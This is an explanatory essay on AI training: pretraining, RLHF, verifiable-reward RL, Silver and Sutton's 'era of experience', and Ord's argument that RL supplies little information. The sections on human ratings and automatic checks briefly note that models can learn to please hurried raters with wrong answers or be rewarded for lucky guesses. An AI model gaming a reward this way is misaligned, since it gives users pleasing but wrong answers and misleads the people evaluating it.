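# From human text to experience as the main source of AI capability

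## How AI models are trained and what is said to be changing

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes in text and produces more text. It is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of mostly human writing, a stage called pretraining. Several further stages, together called post-training, train it to answer questions, write programs and operate a computer. One kind of post-training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure makes the behavior that earned a reward more likely. Some researchers hold that this kind of trial and error will replace human writing as the main source of what AI systems can do, or has already begun to.

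### The training stages

In pretraining, software first splits the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. For each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token the author wrote and adjusts the model's weights slightly to make that token more probable.

Suppose the text includes a school worksheet with the line "A box holds 24 pencils, so 17 boxes hold 408." If the model gives 408 a probability of 0.05, its error at that point is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. At a probability of 0.5, the error falls to about 0.7. Because the numbers differ between worksheets, a model cannot get such lines right from memory alone. It predicts them better if it has learned some multiplication, which is how learning to predict text gives a model abilities. The average error over text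 held back from training is the log-perplexity, the usual measure of pretraining progress. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 on OpenAI's own test text, GPT-4 at about 0.91 and the newest models below 0.8.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, including a question. Asked how many pencils are in 17 boxes of 24, a base model may produce 408, or it may produce another question, because worksheets tend to list one question after another.

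Training the model to imitate chosen examples deals with this. People write good replies to many questions, and the model trains on them with the same next-token method as before. A reply to the pencil question might be "17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, which makes 408 together." After enough examples, the model answers when asked, and it copies the writers' style, including how they break up a calculation.

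Next comes RL from human ratings. The model writes several replies, and a person picks the best. A second network learns to predict these choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. Suppose one reply to the pencil question gives only the correct answer, 408, and another sets out friendly, orderly working that ends in 418. A careful rater prefers the first, but a hurried rater may pick the second, and the model then learns to write replies that please hurried raters.

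In RL with verifiable rewards, a program judges the model's answers. Sebastian Raschka explains in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that "verifiable" means a deterministic procedure can label an answer right or wrong. Mathematics and code are the typical cases. For the pencil question, the model might write sixteen attempts, and the program gives 1 to each attempt that ends in 408 and 0 to the rest. Group Relative Policy Optimization, which SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists among the most popular RL algorithms, then compares each attempt's score with the group average. If four of the sixteen are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25 (the full method also rescales these numbers). The update makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely. If all sixteen fail, every score equals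 the average and the model learns nothing from the question, which is one reason developers start RL from a model that already succeeds sometimes.

Nobody shows the model how to reach 408 at this stage. It might split 17 into 10 and 7, or multiply 17 by 25 and subtract 17. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, writes that models trained on automatic checks learn to break problems into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth until something works. He argues that human examples could hardly have taught this, because nobody knows what the best working looks like for a language model. He adds that imitation and human ratings are short stages by comparison, whereas a reward that the model cannot game allows much longer training. "Cannot game" is too strong, though, because a checker that looks only at the final number rewards a lucky guess as much as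 a correct calculation.

These later stages mix human data and experience. Sometimes the model writes replies and people rate them. Other times a program checks the replies, but a person has usually written the question and often the answer key as well. Pachocki acknowledges that newer methods blur the line between the stages, though he thinks one can still separate the creation of the model from what developers later draw out of it.

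### Silver and Sutton's "era of experience"

The best-known argument that a larger change is under way comes from *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an April 2025 position paper by the RL researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton. They predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from what happens when they act. Silver played a central part in AlphaGo and AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind programs that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go. Sutton, who supervised Silver's doctorate, is a founder of modern RL and won the 2024 Turing Award.

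The outlook goes back to Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that search and learning, the methods that keep improving as computation grows, have in the long run outperformed systems with human knowledge built in. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

Silver and Sutton divide recent AI history into three periods. In the era of simulation, RL systems mastered backgammon, Go, poker, Atari games and StarCraft II, all closed problems with a precisely defined reward. These systems did not extend to open-ended tasks where nobody can specify the reward in advance. The era of human data avoided this problem by training on text about nearly everything, and the field largely dropped RL from experience in favour of systems with much greater breadth. Silver and Sutton argue that this shift lost a system's ability to discover things for itself, as AlphaZero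 had discovered new strategies in chess and Go. The era of experience is meant to combine that ability with the breadth of language models. A chart in the paper, described in The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, shows RL's share of the field's effort and computation peaking around AlphaZero, dipping, and rising again with AlphaProof. Silver and Sutton call the chart a sketch, and it contains no measurements.

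"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses AlphaProof as its main evidence. This DeepMind system writes mathematical proofs in a formal language in which a computer can check every step. It started from about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning, and reached silver-medal standard on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof is good evidence that experience can supply most of a system's data. It is weaker evidence for the paper's wider forecast, because results in medicine or teaching can't be checked as exactly as a proof. AlphaProof also relied on people, since it used human proofs and included a pretrained language model.

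Silver and Sutton expect future agents to have four features. The example of an agent that orders pencils and other supplies for a school can show how each feature would differ from current practice.

*Long streams of experience.* Most language models handle short exchanges and carry little or nothing from one to the next. An agent in the era of experience would keep acting and learning for months or years, and would accept a loss today for a gain much later. The supplies agent would notice that demand jumps each September and order ahead. Silver and Sutton count as learning both changes to a model's weights and adjustments it makes within its running context after feedback.

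*Grounded actions and observations.* A chatbot exchanges text with a user. Silver and Sutton want agents that also run code, call other programs, operate a screen as a person would, read sensors or control a robotic arm in a laboratory. They see the beginnings of this in coding models, which first learned to use tools from human examples and later learned increasingly from running code and observing the result. The supplies agent would place the orders and read the stock counts itself.

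*Grounded rewards.* This is the most important of the four for their argument. Ratings rest on what the two call "human prejudgement": an expert judges a proposed action before anyone has seen what it leads to. An agent rewarded this way cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. A grounded reward measures consequences, such as resting heart rate for a fitness assistant, exam results for a language tutor, or, for the supplies agent, money spent and classrooms that ran out of pencils. People can still supply grounded rewards. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it tasted good gives one, while an expert who approves the recipe on paper does not. Experience and human data are "not exact opposites", they write in a footnote. For example, a dog learns entirely from experience, but people are part of that experience.

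To address the worry that an agent pursuing one crude number will serve nobody, Silver and Sutton propose a reward function that is itself a neural network. It would select and combine signals according to the user's goal, and the user's reported satisfaction would correct it over time. They suggest this could let a small amount of human data steer a large amount of autonomous learning. They offer the idea as a sketch and report no test of it.

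Current models reason in human language, often because developers trained them on human reasoning. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the most efficient medium for thought, and they expect agents to find better ones by trial and error. They also worry that a system trained to imitate human reasoning will inherit its errors. A system trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem through spirits, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago would not get beyond Newtonian mechanics. People moved past these views only by testing ideas against the world. Silver and Sutton therefore propose that an agent learn a world model, which predicts the consequences of its actions. The agent would use this model to plan and would correct it whenever a prediction failed.

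### Three versions of the claim

People who say that experience will take over from human data mean different things by it, and much of the disagreement comes from treating three separate claims as one.

The most modest claim is that most of the computation spent on training will go to experience. This was still a forecast in mid-2025, when SemiAnalysis, a firm of industry analysts, found that RL spending was generally small beside pretraining and asked what kept it from catching up. By the end of that year, Karpathy was writing that RL had taken up computation originally meant for pretraining. Many who work on language models seem comfortable with the claim. In the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Sutton they would agree that the overwhelming share of future compute will go to learning from experience, with a language model as the starting point.

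The capability claim is that most *new* ability comes from experience. It does not follow from the compute claim, since a laboratory can spend heavily on a method that yields little. Karpathy makes the capability claim about 2025, when, by his account, models stayed about the same size, RL runs grew much longer, and most of the progress came from the longer runs. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026) makes the same case from OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 series, which the firm says all use GPT-4o as their base model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, added figures in December 2026, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical pretraining losses (0.904, 0.904 and 0.902) but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. GPT-4.5 predicts text clearly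 better, with a loss of 0.876, but scores 137, below both o1 and o3.

Pachocki takes the opposite view, that pretraining creates the intelligence and RL, like prompting, serves to "elicit the latent capabilities" of the model. Kaplan's figures are consistent with this, because RL that brought out hidden abilities would also raise a model's scores without changing its pretraining loss. But they do show that pretraining loss alone is a poor guide to what a finished model can do. The figures also come from an unusual period. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), reads OpenAI's data as showing that nearly all the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training, but that pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3.

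The radical claim is that human data is unnecessary and that systems that do without it will win. Silver has staked his company, Ineffable Intelligence, on this claim. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by its investor Sequoia Capital, describes the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." Sutton's new company, Oak Lab, also aims to build intelligence from experience instead of large datasets, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026). When Patel asked why not begin with a language model, Sutton granted that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle, but said that in practice it always has been, because researchers get locked into it. His argument rests on the history of the field, and he still has to address the practical point behind the sixteen failed attempts. Patel would start with a language model because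 it gets some answers right, so there is something to reward. Many researchers at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI still expect a lot from language models, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* (2026).

Silver and Sutton take a more moderate position in their joint paper than either man's company does. They make the capability claim outright, writing that experience will become "the dominant medium of improvement", and they expect it to dwarf human data in scale. But they leave room for human data at the start of training and in the reward, and their main example, AlphaProof, used both human proofs and a pretrained model. A reader can therefore accept the whole paper and still reject the no-human-data claim.

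Whichever version is right, it remains an open question how much of the resulting systems' knowledge, concepts, language, conduct and goals would come from human sources. A model may find its own way of multiplying 17 by 24 through RL, but the numerals, the English sentence and the task all came from people. Resemblance to human results doesn't establish human origin, since a system that worked out arithmetic with no human help would also arrive at 408. The question matters in practice because Silver and Sutton themselves warn that moving away from human data and human modes of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret.

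How fast an AI can learn from experience also depends on the task. A computer can attempt a sum thousands of times in the time a person needs to do it once, but a drug trial can't be sped up in this way. Silver and Sutton expect such physical limits to slow AI progress.

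## What it means for experience to be the main source of capability

Whether experience is the main source of an AI system's abilities depends on what counts as experience and how one compares it with human data. Reasonable people can answer these questions differently and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

### Where human data ends and experience begins

Human data is training material that people produced, such as text, code, images, demonstrations and judgments. Experience is data that a system generates by acting and observing what follows, including the rewards it receives. A novel in a pretraining corpus is clearly human data, and a game that AlphaZero played against itself is clearly experience. But some material meets both definitions, because the first depends on who made the material and the second on whether it came from the system's own actions. This is why Silver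 and Sutton say the two are "not exact opposites." In difficult cases, it helps to split a training record into the task, the attempt, the environment's response and the reward, and classify each part separately.

Training on human ratings combines experience with human data, because the model writes the replies and people choose among them. The proportions of each can mislead, because the reward network can score far more replies than any person ever read. Nearly all the records then come from the model, but it can learn from them only what the raters would probably have liked.

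When a model's answers are checked automatically, people still contribute the tasks and tests. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained models on 456,285 mathematics questions, from high-school level to Olympiad problems, and separately on about 2.5 million synthetic questions about databases. In both cases, the model's attempts are experience. The mathematics questions are still human data because they determine what the model can discover, even though it never learns to imitate them. Making such tasks has become a business. In the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on RL environments, the task settings in which models act and earn rewards. When people design these environments, human knowledge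 reaches the model without appearing as text to predict.

A model's own successes can also become pretraining text. Suppose a model solves the pencil problem in four of sixteen attempts, and developers add the four solutions to its successor's pretraining data. Those solutions are still experience, because the first model acted and a check sorted the results. Equating pretraining with human data therefore undercounts experience. The successor does get this experience second-hand, however. Silver and Sutton want data that keeps improving as the agent improves, and they expect a stronger agent to outgrow any fixed method of generating data. A model's unchecked paraphrase of an encyclopedia article is not experience, because it involves no action and no consequence.

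Conversations with users are the hardest case to classify as human data or experience. Suppose a user asks for a short program, the model writes one, and the user replies that it crashes on an empty list. A person wrote that reply, but it also reports a consequence of the model's action. Developers use the reply as human data if they train the model to predict its text, and as experience if they penalize the model for the crash, so its origin alone doesn't determine how to classify it. It is sensible to call the conversation experience when developers use it to teach the model what its action led to, and to record that a person supplied the content.

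### Four measures that disagree

Developers might pretrain a model on 10¹³ tokens of human text and then train it by RL on 10⁸ episodes, where an episode is one complete attempt at a task. If each episode is about 100,000 tokens long, both stages involve about 10¹³ tokens. There are at least four ways to measure whether human text or experience is the main source of the model's capability.

*Share of compute* is the fraction of training computation used for each source. If a token takes the same computation in both stages, the split is even. In practice, RL uses the hardware less efficiently because the model must write its attempts one token at a time. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that pretraining uses 15–35% of a chip's peak speed and RL only 5–20%. At the midpoints of those ranges, the same number of arithmetic operations takes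 twice as long in RL, so the imaginary model would be half RL by operations and two-thirds RL by chip time. The share also depends on which runs one counts. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a minority of research and development compute at all three companies it compared, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. A laboratory could therefore accurately report quite different shares for its final runs and for its research as a whole.

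*Information received* is the number of bits of information each source supplies to the training procedure. Human text could supply the imaginary model with about 300,000 times as much information as experience could, even with compute split equally between them, according to a calculation below.

*Gain at the margin* is the improvement from one more unit of compute. Shen, Li and colleagues studied it in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), using chess because they could control the whole pipeline. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then ran RL on puzzles. A model received a reward only if every move matched the solution. When total compute was small, using nearly all of it for pretraining gave the best results. For the model with 20 million weights,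 the best share of compute to use for RL rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew.

Those shares of compute are for pass@1, the fraction of puzzles that a model solves in a single attempt. On pass@16, the fraction it solves at least once in sixteen attempts, RL did little for the larger models, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. If a laboratory has divided its compute optimally, a little more compute gives the same improvement in either stage, since otherwise the laboratory could do better by moving some from one stage to the other. At 32% RL, pretraining therefore takes most of the compute, but adding a little more to either stage would help equally.

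The trend toward RL may not continue. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026) solved a simplified mathematical model of pretraining, imitation and RL. In the model, when the labels at the imitation stage are noisy, it is better to use more compute on RL, but the optimal share for RL doesn't always rise with total compute.

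For leading models, the evidence on marginal gains is mixed. SemiAnalysis credits post-training and RL with 18 months of OpenAI's gains. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, reads OpenAI's benchmark results less favorably. He estimates that it typically takes 10,000 times more RL compute to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more compute on its answers. In another version of the essay, *How Well Does RL Scale*, he estimates that an improvement like that from one GPT generation to the next would take roughly a million times more RL compute. His estimates are compatible with SemiAnalysis's account because RL started from a very low base and its early increases cost little. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the data behind Ord's scaling estimate is thin. In any case, last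 year's large gains are poor evidence that further spending will produce large gains.

*Loss on removal* is what the system would lose without the source. Shen and colleagues say it is not yet practical to teach a language model to reason through experience alone, because an untrained model has an enormous number of possible outputs and almost never earns a reward. In the mathematical model of Patel and colleagues, an episode that needs T correct decisions earns a reward with probability Pᵀ, where P is the probability of getting each decision right. With six decisions, a model that is right 90% of the time succeeds in 53% of episodes, and one that guesses between two options succeeds in under 2%. With a hundred decisions, even the more accurate model succeeds about once in 38,000 episodes.

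Removing reinforcement learning (RL) from a language model does less damage than removing human data. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) reports that a 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, averages 40.3% on six mathematics tests without RL and 55.2% with it. By this measure, human data is the main source of capability in today's language models. AlphaZero learned without human games, so the main source depends on the system and the task.

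The shares of capability lost by removing each source need not add up to 100%. A rectangle, for example, loses all its area if either its length or its width shrinks to zero, so the two losses add up to 200%. Human data and experience interacted in a similar way in the chess experiment, where models with more pretraining also improved faster under RL. Their rate of improvement rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. Because human data made experience more productive, the credit for the resulting gain can't be split between them by percentage.

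Each version of the claim about experience therefore needs its own measure. Share of compute tests the compute claim, the capability gained by adding a little more of a source tests the capability claim, and the capability lost by removing a source tests the no-human-data claim. The amount of information received from a source tests none of these claims directly, but experience compares worst on that measure.

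### Ord's calculation

Ord made his information argument in an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). The argument compares how much a model can learn from a token of text with how much it can learn from a token of its own attempts.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. More generally, observing an event with probability p provides −log₂ p bits. If a model gives the token 408 a probability of one in eight, then reading 408 on the worksheet provides 3 bits.

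GPT-4 chooses among about 100,000 possible tokens, so identifying one with no other knowledge takes about 16 bits. Knowing how common each token is reduces this to about 11. A well-trained model also uses the preceding text, and Ord estimates that the next token then provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining. As a check, he compares GPT-4's estimated size with its training text. Its roughly 10¹² weights can store some 3×10¹³ bits, and it trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which also gives 3 bits per token. This is loose support at best, since a network need not fill its storage. A model also can't learn from some of the 3 bits, such as those in strangers' phone numbers, because reading more numbers doesn't make new ones easier to predict.

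In RL with a pass/fail reward, the model writes an entire episode and then learns only whether it succeeded. If its chance of success is p, the average information in that result is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If the model succeeds 1% of the time, a success carries 6.6 bits of information and a failure only about 0.014 bits, so the average is 0.08 bits per episode. The average rises to 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10% and 1 bit at 50%. It then falls as success becomes the expected result, returning to 0.08 bits at 99%. The slope of the curve, log₂((1 − p)/p), where p is the success rate, is zero only at p = ½, so 1 bit is the maximum. Ord points out in a footnote that this is a practical problem, because many jobs need a model that succeeds more than 99% of the time, and the training needed to reach that rate supplies very little information per attempt.

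The episodes are long. An early version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and the May 2025 release used about 23,000. Ord uses 10,000 tokens per episode as a round figure for training in that period, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a person an hour or more, he guesses a million tokens per episode, which gives at most a millionth of a bit per token.

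The imaginary model falls between these cases. Its 10¹³ tokens of text provide about 3×10¹³ bits, and its 10⁸ episodes provide at most 10⁸ bits. Experience takes half the compute and supplies about 0.0003% of the information. For the same compute, text would provide 30,000 times as much information as experience if episodes were 10,000 tokens long, and 3 million times as much if they were a million tokens long.

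A real training run gives a similarly small total. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the American AI company Thinking Machines, counts 5.3 million episodes in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version that went straight from pretraining to RL. At 1 bit per episode, the total is about two-thirds of a megabyte, smaller than many photo files.

If RL supplies so little information, a model should need very little room to store what it learns. Thinking Machines tested this with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. On one set of mathematics problems, the company's RL run supplied at most 320,000 bits, and the smallest set of added weights had 3 million. Training only those weights worked as well as training the whole model. Morris and colleagues trained just 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, and raised a Qwen2.5 model's score from 76% to 91% on a set of school-level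 word problems. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions reached only 83%. They acknowledge that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, which would make the result less general. Still, both experiments support Ord's premise that RL adds very little information to a model.

### What the count of bits leaves out

The 13-number result also shows that the count is not a measure of ability, because a change of 208 bits added 15 percentage points. Ord describes his figures as ceilings on what a model could learn and acknowledges that the argument may be much weaker than it first seems.

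One reason is that bits differ in value. Ord notes that a hastily written comment on a discussion board contains plenty of information of very little use, whereas knowing whether an attempt succeeded is almost always relevant to the task. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) compares RL with training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, which gives the model a target at every token. If information density were decisive, imitation would easily beat RL on the same attempts, but in practice it works less well. The essay argues that imitation pushes the model to reproduce every token, including wording that had nothing to do with the success, and that this noise outweighs the useful information.

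Morris and colleagues similarly argue that over repeated attempts at a problem, whatever helps the model succeed tends to occur together with the reward, so its effect accumulates, while accidental differences cancel out. A single worked solution doesn't show which of its parts mattered. *Verification with Transfer* (2026), a theoretical paper, measures the gap between delivered and usable information by how many extra checks of an answer it requires.

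This objection refutes the idea that RL must contribute little because it supplies few bits. But the July 2026 essay goes too far in treating the reward as pure signal, since a checker also rewards lucky guesses. The essay also concedes much of Ord's case. It argues that a few well-targeted bits can change a model slightly but can't teach it a language from scratch. Developers therefore add "mid-training," a stage between pretraining and RL in which the model learns to predict text that resembles the behavior they want. The argument thus strengthens the case for experience as a source of marginal gains, but experience remains just as dependent on human data.

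Partial credit could also raise the limit, but it would remain far below the 300,000 bits that 100,000 tokens of text would offer. If a program must pass ten tests and the reward is the number passed, the reward has eleven possible values and carries at most 3.5 bits. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few of them.

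Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes a method in which a small model writes its own attempts and a stronger one grades each token by how likely it would have been to write the same thing. The article cites results from Alibaba's Qwen team on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. From a starting score of 55.0%, RL reached 67.6% after 17,920 hours of chip time, while token-by-token grading reached 74.4% after 1,800 hours. Sparse rewards evidently make training less efficient. But token-by-token grading needs a teacher that already has the ability, so it can spread a skill more easily than it can create one. It also adds noise. *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* points out that in a closely related method, a token may get a bad grade merely for its style, and that a checked answer is a less biased guide.

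The strongest objection to Ord's conclusion is that an agent observes much more during an episode than the final result. In the database task of Zhu and colleagues, the model can query the database for up to five turns before it answers. The replies can show which tables exist and what they contain, while the reward that follows is a single number. Standard RL lets the model use these replies to choose its next action, but doesn't train it to predict them. Suppose 20,000 of an episode's 100,000 tokens came from the environment and each offered 3 bits, as text does. The imaginary model's 10⁸ episodes would then offer 6×10¹² bits, a fifth of what its pretraining text offers.

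That figure is only an illustration, and much of what a computer prints is useless, like some human text. But it shows that Ord's limit applies to learning from a pass/fail reward. An agent that learned a world model from its observations, as Silver and Sutton propose, would not face this limit. But some of those observations would be web pages and manuals that people wrote, which would also count as human data.

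### Depth and breadth

Ord's best guess about how RL improved reasoning models so much with so little information is that the gains are narrow. DeepMind's early RL systems became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually interfered with learning another, and its Go program could not play tic-tac-toe. But pretraining covered fashion advice and Ming dynasty politics along with the subjects developers cared about, so a better score in one area usually meant progress in others. Ord expects RL to produce great depth where developers apply it, but fewer of the unplanned abilities that users kept finding in GPT-3 and GPT-4.

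Learning only a little information doesn't necessarily make a model's gains narrow. The habit of checking one's work, for example, takes little information to describe but helps with almost everything. A small update can even be an advantage. Zhu and colleagues transferred what a model had learned through RL into a much smaller update, which kept 84–97% of the performance. They then proved a lower bound on its expected accuracy on new questions of the same kind. The bound is the measured accuracy minus a penalty that grows with the update's size in bits, because a larger update has more room to memorize answers. With 450,000 training questions, the penalty is about 3 percentage points for an update of 1,000 bits and nearly 100 for an update of a million bits, which is large enough to make the bound useless. In all four domains they tried, the bound was higher than the original model's accuracy.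 However, it doesn't apply to new kinds of questions, which are what Ord's hypothesis concerns.

Some experiments from 2026 support him. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that as RL improved agents in their training environments, their scores in unseen environments fell. *Gym-V* (2026) trained models on one category of visual tasks at a time and tested them on the others. Training on varied "cognition" tasks improved results in other categories the most, while training on geometry helped least and lowered some scores. Transfer was weaker still between games that take many turns. Training on FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid safely, lowered scores on the number puzzle 2048, apparently because the model carried over a strategy that no longer worked. The study's summary measure counts only improvements, so it somewhat overstates transfer.

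Other experiments count against the hypothesis. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) trained agents that use a computer's command line. Cutting the training domains from eight to four did not lower overall performance. Training on only debugging and system administration still raised scores in untrained domains such as data processing. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a small model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements. The model also improved on four standard tests outside its training, and this improvement came with the RL stage, not with imitation. Real analysis made up only 6.7% of the RL questions, yet the model's score on it doubled from 0.23 to 0.46.

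The number and variety of tasks explain part of the disagreement. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), robot models that practiced a single task in simulation got better at it and often worse at others. Models that practiced many tasks improved on new ones, by up to 58 percentage points when only the scene was new and up to 39 when both the scene and the object were new. The benefit grew with the number of training tasks. Results from DeepMind's Atari agents, which trained on one game at a time, may therefore be a poor guide to RL on thousands of tasks.

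The kind of reward also affects how broadly RL improves a model. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared automatic checks with a reward network based on human preferences, using the same RL algorithm and the same number of questions. Automatic checks improved reasoning but did much less for open-ended conversation. The preference-based reward, applied to open-ended questions, improved conversation and also brought large gains in reasoning and coding. This result challenges Ord's explanation, because a reward network's score is also a single number at the end of an episode. If such a reward can produce broad gains, the number of bits can't be what makes RL narrow. The result also challenges the hope of training without human input, since the reward with the wider effect in this comparison came from human judgments.

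These tests don't rule out a weaker form of Ord's idea. Most look for transfer between neighboring skills, such as one kind of command-line work and another, and many use models of a few billion weights. None tests whether RL gives a leading model unplanned abilities far from its training, which Ord expects to become rarer. For practical purposes, the July 2026 essay may offer the better explanation. It argues that pretraining doesn't generalize very far either, and only seems to because ordinary text contains practice at so many different tasks. If so, RL can become broad in the same way, but someone has to build the tasks. Pretraining got its variety from what people had already written to one another online, whereas Anthropic was reportedly considering spending a billion dollars on environments in a single year.

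## Whether learning from human text is reaching a limit

Silver and Sutton based their forecast on the limits of human data as well as the strengths of experience. They argued that AI systems were running out of things to learn from human data, especially in mathematics, coding and science. Their argument has four steps. Useful human text is finite, and developers have nearly used it up. A system that learns by imitating people cannot go beyond them. Progress from pretraining is already slowing. AI therefore needs a source of data that grows as the learner improves, which experience can provide.

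### How much text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (2024), by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, gives the best-known estimate of the stock of public human text, about 300 trillion tokens with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes text too low in quality to train on and allows for using good text more than once. The paper forecasts that developers would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 if training runs kept growing at their past rate.

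Training runs did not keep growing at that rate. *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (Transformer, 2025) notes that earlier GPT releases were each about a hundred times larger than the last, while GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

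McCandlish's figure of 10²⁶ operations gives a rough estimate of how much text such a model could have used. Training takes about six operations per token for each active weight. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that about 20 tokens per weight made the best use of compute, and at that ratio 10²⁶ operations cover about 18 trillion tokens. Many developers now train smaller models on much more text because small models are cheaper to run. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 trained on about 400 tokens per active weight, and at that ratio the total would be about 82 trillion. Both totals are well below 300 trillion, though the larger one approaches the low end of Epoch's range.

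A run ten times as large would need about 260 trillion tokens at DeepSeek's ratio. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he did not expect a pretraining run of that size until 2027. Developers have probably not used up public text yet, but one more large increase in scale could bring them close, so Epoch's window still looks reasonable.

Repeating text in training extends the supply a little. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as an equal amount of new text. After that, the value of each further pass fell toward zero. Epoch's figure of 300 trillion tokens already includes some repetition, so multiplying it by four would count that repetition twice.

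Developers can also have a model reword existing text, for example by turning an encyclopedia article into a dialogue. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, compared rewording with repetition in its 2025 report on the Kimi K2 model. A model trained on the original texts ten times answered about 24% of a set of short factual questions correctly, while one trained once on each of ten different rewordings answered about 29%. The rewordings made the facts easier to recall by presenting them in more settings, and were not meant to add new ones.

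A strong model can also write training text for a weaker one. *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, a late-2024 article in the newsletter Understanding AI, cites a SemiAnalysis report that Anthropic had finished a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and kept it in-house. According to that report, Anthropic used Opus to generate data for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge its output. This can bring a small model closer to a large one, but it doesn't explain how the large model became good.

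Silver and Sutton described a narrower shortage than Epoch did. They wrote that developers had used, or would soon use, most of the sources that could improve an already strong system. Another million school worksheets would not help a model that already multiplies correctly. Number theory papers might, but there are far fewer of them. Useful text in a field could therefore run short long before developers use up the text on the internet.

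This version is more plausible but harder to test, because how useful a text is depends on the model. A weak model learns little from a research proof beyond its vocabulary. A stronger model may learn more from the same proof, because it can follow the argument to predict the text better. Improving the model can therefore make old text useful again, which token counts don't measure.

### Whether an imitator can do better than its sources

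A perfect copy of a chess player who blunders in every third game will blunder just as often. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) works out when a model trained on many people inherits their mistakes in the same way.

Suppose *k* experts answer questions, and expert *i* gives answer *y* to question *x* with probability *fᵢ*(*y*|*x*). If each expert contributes equally to the data, a model that imitates the data perfectly learns the average of the experts:

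f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x).

A score such as the share of correct answers is an average over these probabilities, so the model's score is the average of the experts' scores. That average cannot exceed the best expert's score, so imitation has a ceiling in this setting as long as the model picks its answers with exactly the frequencies it learned.

Users rarely run a model that way. A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how strongly the model favors its most likely answers. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose 60 percent of a group of pupils' answers to 17 × 24 are 408, and the rest divide equally among four different mistakes. At a temperature of 1, a model that imitates the pupils also answers 408 with probability 0.6. At 0.5, the probability rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 4 × 0.01), or 0.9, and at 0.25 it is above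 0.99. Low temperature works like a majority vote. Because the wrong answers are divided among different mistakes, the model becomes more reliable than any of the pupils.

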